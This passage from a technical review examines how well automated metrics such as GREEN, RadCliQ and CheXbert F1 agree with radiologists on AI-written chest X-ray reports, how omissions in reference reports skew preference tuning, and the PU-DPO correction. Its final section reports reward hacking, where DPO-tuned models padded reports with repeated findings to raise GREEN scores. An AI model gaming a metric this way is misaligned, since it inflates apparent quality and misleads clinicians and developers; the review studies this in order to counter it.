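Agreement on individual error categories was weaker. Judged against the average radiologist, the grader counted significant invented findings accurately in 34 per cent of reports and significant missed findings in 38 per cent. GPT-4, whose answers the grader was trained to reproduce, did about as well, with 32 and 40 per cent.

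Ostmeier and colleagues also ran a test that is much closer to preference tuning. They took the 50 ReXVal studies and another 50 from the MIMIC-CXR test set, and had an image-captioning model write two reports for each. Two radiologists, one with more than 5 years of experience and the other with more than 25, looked at the X-ray, chose the better report and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers left out cases on which the radiologists disagreed.

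| Rule for choosing the better report | Agreement with the radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 23% | 13–36% |
| Fewer errors, counted by GREEN's grader | 57% | 43–70% |
| Fewer errors, counted by GPT-4 | 60% | 47–74% |
| Higher GREEN score | 62% | 49–75% |
| Higher GREEN score, with GPT-4 as grader | 68% | 55–79% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so GREEN's 62 per cent could be due to chance, but agreement was higher when the radiologists were more confident. GPT-4's 23 per cent is far worse than guessing, which suggests that something other than poor judgement was involved, perhaps ties counted as errors. If so, ties may have lowered the other figures too.

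The width of the intervals suggests that only about 50 of the 100 cases remained after the exclusions. If so, the two radiologists agreed about half the time, no more often than they would by chance. The captioning model may have written pairs of reports that were about equally bad. Such low agreement is a serious weakness in the most relevant test of GREEN. The ReXVal correlation can't make up for it, because the 200 reports form 19,900 pairs, of which only 300 (1.5 per cent) consist of two reports on the same X-ray.

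### One small benchmark, many metrics

PhysioNet, which hosts ReXVal, lists 232 publications that cite the dataset. ReEvalMed, by Li and colleagues, identifies GREEN, GEMA-Score, MRScore and ReFINE as metrics that build on ReXVal's six error categories. Researchers commonly validate such metrics by measuring how well they correlate with ReXVal's error counts. They have thus used the same 50 X-rays to help define what counts as an error, to set RadCliQ's weights and to test its successors.

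Repeated use of ReXVal makes its results less reliable, even without direct training on it. If many teams try several prompts or formulas and publish the one with the highest correlation, some of the improvement will be luck. Ostmeier and colleagues gave the risk of overfitting to ReXVal as a reason for collecting preferences, although half of their cases came from the same studies.

Other expert datasets are now available. *ReFiSco* contains radiologists' evaluations of reports on 60 MIMIC-CXR studies, but it draws on the same hospital's archive as ReXVal. *RadEval* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) offers more than 450 labels for clinically significant errors, along with standardised versions of the common metrics, which would help with discrepancies like those in the table of tau values.

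### CLARITY: judgements made from the images

*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because a current model wrote the candidate reports and radiologists judged them against the X-rays. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, received the images and the reason for the examination and wrote ten reports for each of 293 studies. The studies, one per patient, came from the MIMIC-CXR test set.

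Two board-certified radiologists assessed the reports on 97 of these studies using CLARITY, a scheme with 12 categories, including pleural effusion, pneumothorax and foreign material. For each category, they recorded whether it was clinically relevant and whether the report was correct, incorrect or missing something. A report is *admissible* if it is correct in every relevant category, so inventing a minor bone change might not make a report inadmissible, but missing a pneumothorax normally would. The 970 reports required 23,280 labels, and 39.4 per cent of the reports were admissible.

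For each study, Kontogeorgis and colleagues then averaged each metric over the ten reports and compared this average with the share of the ten that were admissible. They reversed the sign of RadCliQ so that higher is better for every metric. The table gives Spearman's correlation, an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks.

| Metric | Correlation with admissibility | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
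| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1, positive labels | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

GREEN is well ahead here, whereas on ReXVal it was barely distinguishable from ROUGE-L. Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest this is because GREEN, like CLARITY, separates significant errors from insignificant ones. It may also be because MedGemma's wording differs from that of the Boston radiologists, which makes shared wording a poorer guide to shared content than it was in ReXVal. RadCliQ is almost level with BERTScore, so its clinical components and fitted weights added little to BERTScore.

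The CheXbert F1 result shows no sign of the positive relationship that researchers assume when they use this score to measure clinical accuracy, but it is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that higher scores go with worse reports. The labeller may not be the problem, because CheXbert similarity, which uses the same model's internal representation of each report, reached 0.386. One possible cause is that a patient with many obvious abnormalities gives a model more labels to match, which can raise F1, but also more chances to make an error that matters.

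These results affect how far the training experiments can be trusted. CheXalign's main results were CheXbert F1 scores, although Hein and colleagues pooled them over a whole test set rather than scoring each report. RadVLM's reward, RadCliQ, correlates only moderately with admissibility. GREEN correlates most strongly, which is another reason to trust RadVLM's gain on GREEN more than its larger gain on RadGraph F1.

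Kontogeorgis and colleagues also used CLARITY to test what happens when a developer relies on a metric to decide which reports are acceptable. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidates with a chosen probability that at least one is acceptable. They set that probability at 70 per cent and counted a report as acceptable if its CheXbert F1 was at least 0.4. When they used the radiologists' judgements of acceptability instead, one method returned about five of the ten reports, and its sets contained an acceptable report only 67 to 68 per cent of the time. Another reached 75 to 76 per cent, but only by returning nearly all ten.

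In one run with a lower target, the second method returned all ten of MedGemma's reports for every study, and in 23 per cent of studies none of the ten was admissible. If every report had the same 39.4 per cent chance of being admissible, this would happen in fewer than 1 per cent of studies. Much of the variation in admissibility must therefore be between easy and difficult X-rays. A metric can have a high correlation in this analysis if its scores separate easy X-rays from difficult ones, even if they don't help in choosing among the ten reports on any one X-ray.

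The study is also limited because all the reports came from one model and one hospital's archive. The 97 imaging studies were those the radiologists had time to complete, not a random sample. Both radiologists were among the paper's authors, and one had helped design the scheme. They could also see the original report, which may have biased their judgements towards it and so favoured metrics that use it as the reference. Even so, they rated 30 of the 97 original reports inadmissible.

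### Deliberate errors

Correlations over natural reports don't show which errors a metric misses. In Li and colleagues' tests with known changes, GREEN's average score was about the same for significant errors as for harmless changes. Differences between the tests can explain why GREEN still reached 0.700 in CLARITY. The MedGemma reports used in CLARITY can contain several errors, and averaging over ten reports cancels much of the grader's noise. Li and colleagues' pairs usually contain one targeted change, so a single misjudgement by the grader determines the score.

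GREEN's results also varied with the type of error. Reports with a seriously wrong size or distance, such as a 3 cm mass described as 8 cm, averaged 83.9, and those that misstated how certain a diagnosis was averaged 83.8. Reports that used terminology wrongly averaged 73.2. ReXVal has no separate category for size or for certainty, so a metric can correlate well with its error counts and still handle both types of error badly.

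In the test with five levels of severity, the worst level contained reports that contradicted themselves, for example by stating that a catheter had been removed and later describing it as badly placed. All nine metrics gave these reports higher average scores than reports with several ordinary errors, though the sample was tiny. A contradiction needs only one extra sentence, and the rest of the text can still match the reference.

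Li and colleagues object to treating ReXVal correlations as proof of clinical validity, partly because the radiologists recorded no reasons for their decisions. If a radiologist marked a missed effusion as insignificant, nobody can tell whether the effusion was tiny, already known or overlooked. Li and colleagues' own dataset includes an explanation for each pair, but it measures sensitivity to chosen errors and can't show how often a model makes those errors in practice.

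### Other kinds of medical text

A metric that works for chest X-rays may fail on another type of scan. Ostmeier and colleagues tested GREEN's grader on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, where its count of significant errors was off by 5.31 on average. The reports had about 9.2 such errors each, so the count was off by 58 per cent. On a mixture of X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound reports it was off by 47 per cent, compared with 23 per cent on the chest X-ray reports in the original test set. Training on about 40,000 further pairs from the mixed set reduced the discrepancy to 34 per cent for abdominal CT and 27 per cent for the mixture. GPT-4 provided the comparison counts for the chest X-rays and the mixture, so those figures measure how well the grader imitates GPT-4, not how well it agrees with doctors.

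In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues found a similar problem in translation, where metrics trained on human ratings agreed less with people on biomedical text. Such a metric learns which errors mattered to the raters in its training data, and those may not be the errors that matter in a drug leaflet or a trial report. The same could happen with RadCliQ and PrefBERT, which also depend on human judgements from one kind of text. BLEU has no fitted weights, so it avoids this problem, but its agreement with experts still depends on how much wording varies in the field.

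Evidence on clinical notes is thinner. *Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study by Adams and colleagues that compared four metrics, including BERTScore, with human annotations of summaries of patients' hospital stays. The metrics correlated well with the annotations overall but had difficulty with errors that require deep clinical knowledge to recognise, such as missing or incorrect information, which include some of the errors a doctor would care about most.

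Xie and colleagues cite work on medical research summaries in which only 54 per cent of model-written summaries agreed with the original systematic review about the direction of a treatment's effect. CheXbert's 14 labels and GREEN's six categories would be little help in detecting such disagreements, and researchers working on these summaries have built metrics specifically to compare the direction of the evidence.

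The choice of expert also depends on the task. For *MedVAL-Bench*, a collection of model-written medical texts, 12 physicians judged clinical relevance and factual consistency. Internists assessed notes written from conversations with patients, radiologists assessed impressions written from reports, and bilingual residents assessed texts in Spanish. A developer moving from X-rays to clinical notes would need to validate the metric again with different specialists, which reduces the saving from using it.

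### Disagreement among experts

No metric can agree perfectly with experts who disagree with one another. In ReXVal, the two most similar radiologists differed by 0.50 significant errors per report on average, and the two least similar by 1.37. These are large differences, since the reports averaged only about 1.6 errors of any kind. GREEN's grader differed from the individual radiologists by 1.02 on average, somewhat more than the 0.83 by which they differed from each other. (The figure of 1.54 that Ostmeier and colleagues give for its distance from the average radiologist can't measure the same thing, because the distance from an average is never greater than the average distance.)

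Some of this disagreement comes from differences in strictness. A radiologist who finds one more error than a colleague in every report will still rank the reports in the same order, and only the order matters for DPO. Other differences affect the order. Li and colleagues averaged the correlations between pairs of ReXVal radiologists for each error category and set of candidates. For significant errors, the averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.55. For insignificant errors, none exceeded 0.32, and 8 of the 24 were slightly negative. These correlations are unstable because many categories contain few errors, but they leave little doubt that radiologists have trouble agreeing on which minor errors to count.

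A simple model shows how much this limits a metric. Suppose each expert's score is the true quality of a report plus random error, and the errors of different experts are independent and equally large. If the correlation between two experts is $\rho$, a perfect metric would have the following correlation with the average of $k$ experts:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

| Correlation between two experts | One expert | Average of two | Average of six |
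|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Averaging more experts raises the limit because their random errors partly cancel, so comparing a metric's correlation with the correlation between experts can be misleading. Ostmeier and colleagues call GREEN's tau of 0.63 competitive with the range of 0.48 to 0.64 between individual radiologists. But they measured GREEN against the combined counts of all six radiologists, which are easier to match than any one radiologist's counts. Their results table also lists a much higher figure, 0.81, for agreement between experts. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and not directly to tau, but combining experts should affect both similarly.

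The model also assumes that experts' errors are random. If all six radiologists overlook the same kind of error, they will agree closely, and a metric that detects it will appear wrong. Letting the radiologists see the X-ray might solve this, but asking more radiologists from the same hospital would not.

For CLARITY, the highest correlation a metric could reach is unknown, because Kontogeorgis and colleagues don't report how often their two radiologists agreed. They call for studies with repeated independent annotations. Without such data, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap between GREEN's 0.700 and a perfect correlation comes from the metric and how much from inconsistency in the radiologists' annotations.

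## Incomplete and mistaken reference reports

A metric could compare each candidate report with the reference perfectly and still reward the wrong candidate, because the reference may be wrong about the X-ray. In the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, radiologists rated 30 of 97 original reports inadmissible. Training compares only candidates for the same X-ray, so a faulty reference does harm when one candidate is right about something the reference gets wrong and another isn't. This can happen when a model is starting to detect a finding that radiologists tend to leave out.

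### Four defects and their effect on the score

Radiologists sometimes leave out a finding that the image shows. Suppose a doctor in intensive care orders an X-ray to check a breathing tube, and the patient also has a mildly enlarged heart. The reference report reads "Endotracheal tube in good position. No pneumothorax." One candidate repeats both statements and adds that the heart is mildly enlarged, while another only repeats them. If GREEN's grader counts the enlarged heart as a significant invented finding, the better candidate scores 2/3 and the other scores 1. CheXbert F1 gives the same two scores, because the better candidate has one more positive label than the reference. Preference tuning with either metric would therefore train the model to leave out the enlarged heart.

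A third candidate might wrongly state that the heart is normal. The grader then has to decide whether a reference that doesn't mention the heart implies that it is normal, and language models differ widely on this. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, had eight models check single sentences against AI-written checklists of findings. Some sentences denied a finding that the checklist did not mention, and were correct according to labels extracted from the reports. One model accepted 1 per cent of these and another accepted 97 per cent. When the researchers listed every unmentioned finding as absent, seven of the eight models accepted nearly all the correct denials, but they also accepted at least 90 per cent of the false ones.

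Plain mistakes have a similar effect. If the radiologist dictated "left" for an effusion on the right, a metric that records the side penalises the correct candidate and gives full credit to one that repeats the error. Such errors go in both directions, so over thousands of X-rays they mostly add noise, but a shared habit of judgement does not average out. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) gives an example from knee MRI. Reports mentioned joint fluid 88 per cent of the time, yet it was the finding on which an image-reading model most outperformed the reports in agreement with expert readers. The reports often recorded the fluid as absent, which suggests that the reporting radiologists needed to see more of it than the experts did before calling it present.

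Other statements in reference reports are true, but nobody could derive them from the image. A radiologist who has yesterday's X-ray can write that an effusion has decreased, but a model that receives only today's image can't detect the change. If one candidate reports a small effusion and another says the effusion has decreased, GREEN can count the missing change as an error in the first and a correct guess as a match in the second. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) also lists earlier procedures as information that an image may not reveal.

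Two radiologists can see the same things and write different reports. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite references to reflect 12 differences in radiologists' reporting habits, such as whether they list every normal structure or concentrate on the abnormalities. In one example, a model's report missed a small nodule but described the normal findings correctly. The report scored 0.833 on GREEN against the original reference but 0 against a rewrite that condensed the normal findings, although radiologists had checked that the two references were clinically equivalent.

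Such differences can also change which model appears better. On MIMIC-CXR, Libra had a significantly better RadCliQ score than CheXOne with the original references. Across the 12 kinds of rewritten reference, Libra won twice, tied four times and lost six times. The effect is probably smaller within a GRPO group, because candidates from a single policy usually resemble one another in style more than reports from two models do. But rewarding the archive's style pushes the policy in the same direction on every X-ray. This isn't always a fault. Jeong and colleagues point out that following a hospital's conventions may be part of writing a good report there.

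Style affects some metrics more than others. Jeong and colleagues measured how much a rewrite's effect on a metric's average score varied across models and datasets, relative to the metric's normal variation. The average spread was 0.74 for RadGraph F1, 0.51 for RadCliQ, 0.25 for GREEN, and 0.08 for CRIMSON, a newer language-model grader that ignores normal findings.

### How often reports omit findings

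Omissions are more harmful than random slips because they all skew reports in the same direction. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, call them *omission noise* and measured how common they are. Two radiologists re-read X-rays from a sample of 332 in the CheXpert collection. The researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist considered it definitely or probably present, then checked whether the original report mentioned it.

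| Finding | Omission rate | Hidden positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The omission rate is how often a report leaves out a finding when the X-ray shows it. The hidden positive rate is how often the X-ray shows a finding when the report doesn't mention it. For enlarged hearts, the hidden positive rate is only about 7 per cent, but the omission rate is 44 per cent. A developer who checked only the hidden positive rate would find little wrong with these references.

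Counting findings that only one radiologist saw probably raises these rates, but they are even higher in a second set of 500 CheXpert X-rays, which five radiologists labelled by majority vote. The original reports did not mention 102 of 151 enlarged hearts (68 per cent), 80 of 153 cases of atelectasis (52 per cent) and 20 of 104 effusions (19 per cent).

### Deriving the PU-DPO correction

Kobayashi and colleagues propose positive-unlabeled DPO (PU-DPO), which treats an unmentioned finding as unlabelled instead of absent. It uses pairs of reports that differ in one finding. The model writes a report, and a second language model edits what the report says about a finding, such as a small left effusion, to match the reference. The second model then writes one version that mentions the effusion, $a^+$, and one that omits it, $a^-$.

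Let $f(x)$ be the probability, under DPO's formula, that $a^+$ is better than $a^-$ for X-ray $x$. If the true state of every X-ray were known, the loss would be

$$R = \alpha R_p^{+} + (1-\alpha) R_n^{-}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the prevalence, the share of X-rays that show the effusion. $R_p^{+}$ is the average of $-\log f(x)$ over X-rays with the effusion, and $R_n^{-}$ is the average of $-\log(1-f(x))$ over those without it. The developer can't calculate $R_n^{-}$, because a report that doesn't mention an effusion may belong to either group. But the average of $-\log(1-f(x))$ over *all* X-rays, $R_X^{-}$, needs no labels, and it is a mixture of the two groups:

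$$R_X^{-} = \alpha R_p^{-} + (1-\alpha) R_n^{-}$$

where $R_p^{-}$ is the average of $-\log(1-f(x))$ over X-rays with the effusion. Solving for the unknown term and substituting it into the first equation gives

$$R = \alpha R_p^{+} + \left(R_X^{-} - \alpha R_p^{-}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the loss for X-rays without the effusion, calculated by subtracting the contribution of X-rays that show it from the loss for all X-rays. The X-rays whose reports mention the effusion are used to represent all X-rays that show it. In a small batch, the bracketed term can be negative, in which case the software sets it to zero.

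This method assumes that, within a type of finding, the chance that a report mentions the finding does not depend on the X-ray, and that the developer knows $\alpha$. It also treats every positive mention as correct, so it does not correct for false findings in the reference.

Suppose 40 of 100 X-rays show an effusion, and the reports mention 30 of those 40. The model's $f(x)$ is 0.8 on every X-ray with an effusion and 0.3 on the rest. The relevant losses are $-\log 0.8 = 0.223$, $-\log 0.2 = 1.609$ and $-\log 0.7 = 0.357$.

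| Treatment of unmentioned effusions | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| True state known | 0.4 × 0.223 + 0.6 × 0.357 | 0.303 |
| All treated as absent | 0.3 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 1.609 + 0.6 × 0.357 | 0.442 |
| PU-DPO | 0.4 × 0.223 + (0.858 − 0.4 × 1.609) | 0.303 |

The average over all 100 X-rays is 0.4 × 1.609 + 0.6 × 0.357 = 0.858. PU-DPO recovers the true loss without identifying which ten reports omitted an effusion.

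Minimizing the uncorrected loss also trains $f(x)$ toward the wrong value. Only three in four X-rays with an effusion have a report that mentions it, so the uncorrected loss on these X-rays is lowest when $f(x)$ is 0.75, whereas the true loss keeps falling as $f(x)$ approaches 1. If reports omit a finding more than half the time, the uncorrected loss is lowest when the model favors leaving it out, even on X-rays that show it.

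A wrong estimate of the prevalence, $\alpha$, can cancel PU-DPO's correction. In this example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.3, the share of reports that mention the effusion, returns the loss to 0.442. Kobayashi and colleagues ran into this case in an experiment where half the X-rays showed an effusion. They had deleted 20 per cent of the mentions, leaving mentions for 40 per cent of the X-rays. PU-DPO scored an F1 of 0.84 with the true $\alpha$ of 0.5, but only 0.79 with 0.4, about the same as ordinary DPO (0.80). An overestimate of 0.6 gave 0.86, with slightly more false findings. Their appendix therefore advises erring on the high side, but the main text calls a low estimate safe. Raising $\alpha$ favours detection over avoiding false findings, so the choice depends on whether missed or false findings do more harm.

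### Gains in the experiments

In experiments with deleted mentions, the correction worked as the derivation predicts. When the researchers removed 30 per cent of the mentions of cardiomegaly, the model trained with ordinary DPO reported 68 per cent of enlarged hearts, and the model trained with PU-DPO reported 78 per cent. However, PU-DPO was somewhat less accurate on normal hearts, at 87 per cent against 91 per cent for ordinary DPO. The researchers deleted the mentions at random, so the first assumption held by design.

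To test on real omissions, they trained three models on ordinary reports from two archives. The table shows F1 pooled over effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly. DPO uses the same edited pairs as PU-DPO but treats unmentioned findings as absent.

| Archive and model | Before | SFT | GRPO with RadCliQ | DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, LLaVA-Rad | 0.790 | 0.769 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.840 |
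| CheXpert, MedGemma | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.841 |
| CheXpert, NV-Reason | 0.814 | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.818 |
| MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Rad | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.821 |
| MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.807 |
| MIMIC-CXR, NV-Reason | 0.729 | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.752 |

SFT lowered the score in every row, as one would expect if the models learned to imitate omissions. GRPO with a reference-based reward raised it in three rows and lowered it in three, but it used a fixed set of candidates from the starting model, which Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge may understate its performance. PU-DPO had the best score in every row, but for LLaVA-Rad and MedGemma, most of the improvement came from the edited pairs, and the correction itself added between 0.011 and 0.032.

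Part of the gain also reflects a greater tendency to report findings. On CheXpert, LLaVA-Rad's specificity (the share of absent findings that it did not report) fell from 0.890 to 0.817. The table covers only findings that the original report explicitly affirmed or denied, so it does not directly measure performance on omitted ones. On the 500 X-rays with majority labels, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings than DPO overall, but Kobayashi and colleagues consider the sample too small to establish a consistent improvement.

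### When omission depends on the image

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute omissions to subtle findings and to the purpose of the scan, which is hard to reconcile with omission at random. They try to reduce the problem by splitting conditions into types such as "small left effusion" and assuming only that omissions are random within each type. But mild cases still differ from one another, and a radiologist checking a tube in intensive care may leave out an enlarged heart that they would mention in an outpatient's report.

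PU-DPO leaves the label of each individual X-ray unchanged, so every X-ray with an unmentioned effusion still pushes the model towards leaving effusions out. To offset this, PU-DPO uses the X-rays with mentioned effusions to push the model harder in the other direction. The two pushes cancel if the two groups of X-rays look alike. But if the mentioned effusions are large and obvious and the unmentioned ones are faint, the model can learn to report the obvious ones and omit the faint ones, which the correction should recover.

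To test the assumption, the researchers used the set of 500 to compare numerical representations of X-rays whose reports mentioned a finding with those of X-rays whose reports omitted it. For cardiomegaly, the finding that reports omitted most often, the two groups differed significantly ($p$ = 0.016), and PU-DPO recovered no more omitted cases than ordinary DPO. The test detected no difference for atelectasis ($p$ = 0.98) or effusion ($p$ = 0.94), but this doesn't prove that reports omitted them at random, because there were only 20 unmentioned effusions and the test compared whole conditions instead of the narrower types to which the assumption applies.

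The prevalence is also uncertain. In the first reading study, 7.2 per cent of the reports that did not mention an enlarged heart were for patients who had one. In the set of 500, the figure must be at least 22 per cent, since at most 454 reports did not mention an enlarged heart and 102 of those were for patients who had one. The two samples contain different patients, but a developer who took $\alpha$ from one and applied it to the other would be far off.

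### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Researchers noticed statements about unseen scans long before the term "omission noise" existed. Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, removed such statements from MIMIC-CXR reports, either by having GPT-3 rewrite the text or by deleting individual words, and then retrained a model. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found invented references to earlier scans in 43 per cent of a model's reports. Retraining after deleting sentences that referred to earlier scans from the training reports cut these invented references by 99.8 per cent but lowered F1 on disease labels by 4 per cent.

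Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO on a model that had already learned to refer to prior exams it had not seen. They selected 20,000 reports likely to contain a comparison. GPT-4 marked how much of each line depended on an earlier scan, then copied, rewrote or dropped the line. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". The edited report was the chosen text and the radiologist's original was the rejected one, so training moved the model away from the reference.

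Most lines in a pair are identical. The researchers also tried giving those lines half the normal weight or none. The table shows how often each version of the model referred to an earlier scan, according to a keyword search. It also shows how often each version made a major error, according to a radiologist or trainee who compared its reports with the originals for 33 studies.

| Training | Lines citing an earlier scan, per report | Reports with a major error |
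|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.34 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

SFT on the edited reports barely reduced how often the model made such references, perhaps because GPT-4 had removed only about 60 per cent of them and SFT provides no examples to avoid. The version with the fewest references had the most major errors. Banerjee and colleagues describe its accuracy as slightly worse, but the gap between 85 and 64 per cent is large, though 33 studies are too few to measure it precisely.

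They scored all the models against both the original and the edited references. With the original references, the untuned model had a higher RadGraph F1 than the model trained with standard DPO (0.201 against 0.194). With the edited references, the DPO model was marginally ahead (0.193 against 0.192). Neither difference is significant, but DPO's advantage on RadCliQ also grew, from 0.06 to 0.09. Scoring against the original references therefore seems to miss some of the benefit of removing invented comparisons.

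### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Defects it can reduce | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the references | Unsupported statements | A language model's work on every report | Can't restore what the radiologist left out |
| Several references | Differences of style and emphasis | Rewriting, checking and repeated scoring | Rewrites share the original's omissions and mistakes |
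| Image-based checks | Omissions, mistakes and unsupported statements | A model that reads X-rays reliably | The checker's own errors |
| Expert adjudication | All four | Specialists' time on every X-ray | Experts disagree |

Editing reports takes fairly little computing time. Kobayashi and colleagues generated, corrected and edited reports for 10,000 X-rays in 5.9 hours. A radiologist then audited 70 pairs, gave a verdict on 69, and found 67 of those usable. But in the 20 cases where the original report mentioned the finding, only 14 of the chosen texts were clinically correct. Most of the other six were wrong because the editing model had copied a diagnosis that the report stated too confidently. The radiologists who wrote those reports may have had a side view that justified their confidence, while the model received only a frontal view.

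Using several references instead of one requires more checking. Jeong and colleagues recruited 13 radiologists to assess 480 rewrites and found that only six could have led a doctor to a different decision. They recommend using the rewrites for evaluation. In training, scoring every candidate against 12 rewrites as well as the original would increase RadVLM's 1.2 million comparisons to about 16 million. Extra references also brought little benefit when Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU.

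An image-based check could reward a correct finding that the reference omits, but current checkers are weak. Vosoughi and colleagues trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray, then used the checklist to judge report sentences. They tested it on pairs of X-rays whose labels differed only in the finding that the sentence described. A simple rule applied to the checklists scored about 3 before training and 16 after, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the image and 100 means perfect discrimination. After training, the rule still rejected 38 per cent of the sentences that agreed with the label. The labels came from reports, so a checker trained this way can also learn to overlook what radiologists omit. Combining sources may work better. In the knee MRI analysis, a mixture of report labels and an image model's predictions agreed with experts better than either did alone,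 though the comparison used only 46 scans.

Expert adjudication addresses all four defects in the reference itself, and a corrected reference can be used to score any number of candidates. At two minutes per X-ray, however, one radiologist would need about 2,700 hours for the 80,000 examples in CheXalign, and a majority vote needs at least three radiologists. Adjudicating a few hundred X-rays is feasible. That is too few to train on, but a developer can use them to estimate how often reports omit each finding and supply that estimate to PU-DPO. Kobayashi and colleagues tried this with the set of 500, alongside an estimate that needed no expert labels. They tested on the same 500 X-rays, so the results for the expert-based estimate may be too favourable.

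## How training exploits a metric, and countermeasures

Training makes any feature that raises the score more common, whether or not it improves the report. When a metric is used as a training signal, its errors lead the model to write more of the reports it scores too highly, which doesn't happen when the metric only evaluates finished reports. *Overoptimisation*, also called reward hacking, is training that keeps raising the score while real quality stalls or falls. The resulting faults depend on the metric, and different metrics can cause opposite faults.

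### Repetition under GREEN

Hein and colleagues encountered the problem while choosing training settings for CheXagent. They trained several versions with each preference method and compared them on validation X-rays. The DPO version with the highest GREEN score wrote reports averaging 140.2 words, compared with 55.8 for CheXagent before preference tuning and 58.4 for the radiologists' reports. Most of the added text repeated or paraphrased earlier statements.

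Repetition raises the GREEN score if the grader counts a repeated finding as another match. A report with three matches and two significant errors scores 0.60. If it repeats two of the correct findings and the grader counts them again, it has five matches and two errors, and scores 0.71. Repetition does little to raise BERTScore, which averages over words, because a repeated sentence barely changes the average. Consistent with this, Hein and colleagues found that higher GREEN scores went with longer reports for every method except ORPO, but saw no such trend with BERTScore.

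The preference pairs contained only a small length bias. Reports chosen by GREEN were 6.9 per cent longer than the rejected ones, and those chosen by BERTScore were 5.8 per cent longer. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO amplified a slight preference for long answers in its training data. A 151 per cent increase in length after training on pairs that differed by about 7 per cent suggests that DPO amplified the bias here too.

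Their remedy was length-controlled GREEN, which divides the score by the candidate's length relative to the reference whenever the candidate is longer:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\ell_{\text{candidate}} / \ell_{\text{reference}},\; 1)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of words. The table shows the average report length when each score selected the settings.

| Model and training | Selected by GREEN | Selected by LC-GREEN |
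|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before preference tuning | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| with DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| with LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| with IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| with KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| with ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| CheXagent-2 before preference tuning | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| with DPO | 60.9 | 54.7 |

LC-GREEN was used only to select among the trained models. Relabelling the training pairs and repeating the training would have taken too much computing time, so the pairs still favoured longer reports. LC-GREEN could only rule out the settings under which training had picked up that bias most strongly. LC-DPO's loss includes a length term, but its reports still doubled in length when plain GREEN was used to select the settings. A length term therefore does not prevent this growth if it is too weak and the selection rule rewards length.

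Some of the effect remained in the final models. On the CheXpert Plus test reports, DPO with GREEN pairs raised the GREEN score by 30 per cent but LC-GREEN by only 10 per cent, so much of the gain came with extra words. With KTO, the increases were 37 and 31 per cent. DPO with BERTScore pairs raised GREEN by 12 per cent and LC-GREEN by 3 per cent, so BERTScore pairs did not prevent lengthening on every archive.

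Longer reports can be appropriate. CheXagent-2's reports were initially about 12 words shorter than the radiologists' on average, and DPO brought them close to the radiologists' average length. LC-GREEN can penalise a report that is longer for a good reason. If the reference omits an enlarged heart and a candidate mentions it, making the candidate 20 per cent longer than the reference, the candidate loses a sixth of its score even if the grader counts no error. LC-GREEN doesn't change the scores of candidates shorter than the reference, so it can't correct a metric that rewards leaving things out.

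### Short reports and lists of entities under RadGraph F1

Gundersen and colleagues found the opposite fault when they trained RadVLM with four rewards, keeping the rest of the GRPO setup the same. One reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU designed to score single sentences.

| Reward | Characters per report | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
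| None (before GRPO) | 207 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
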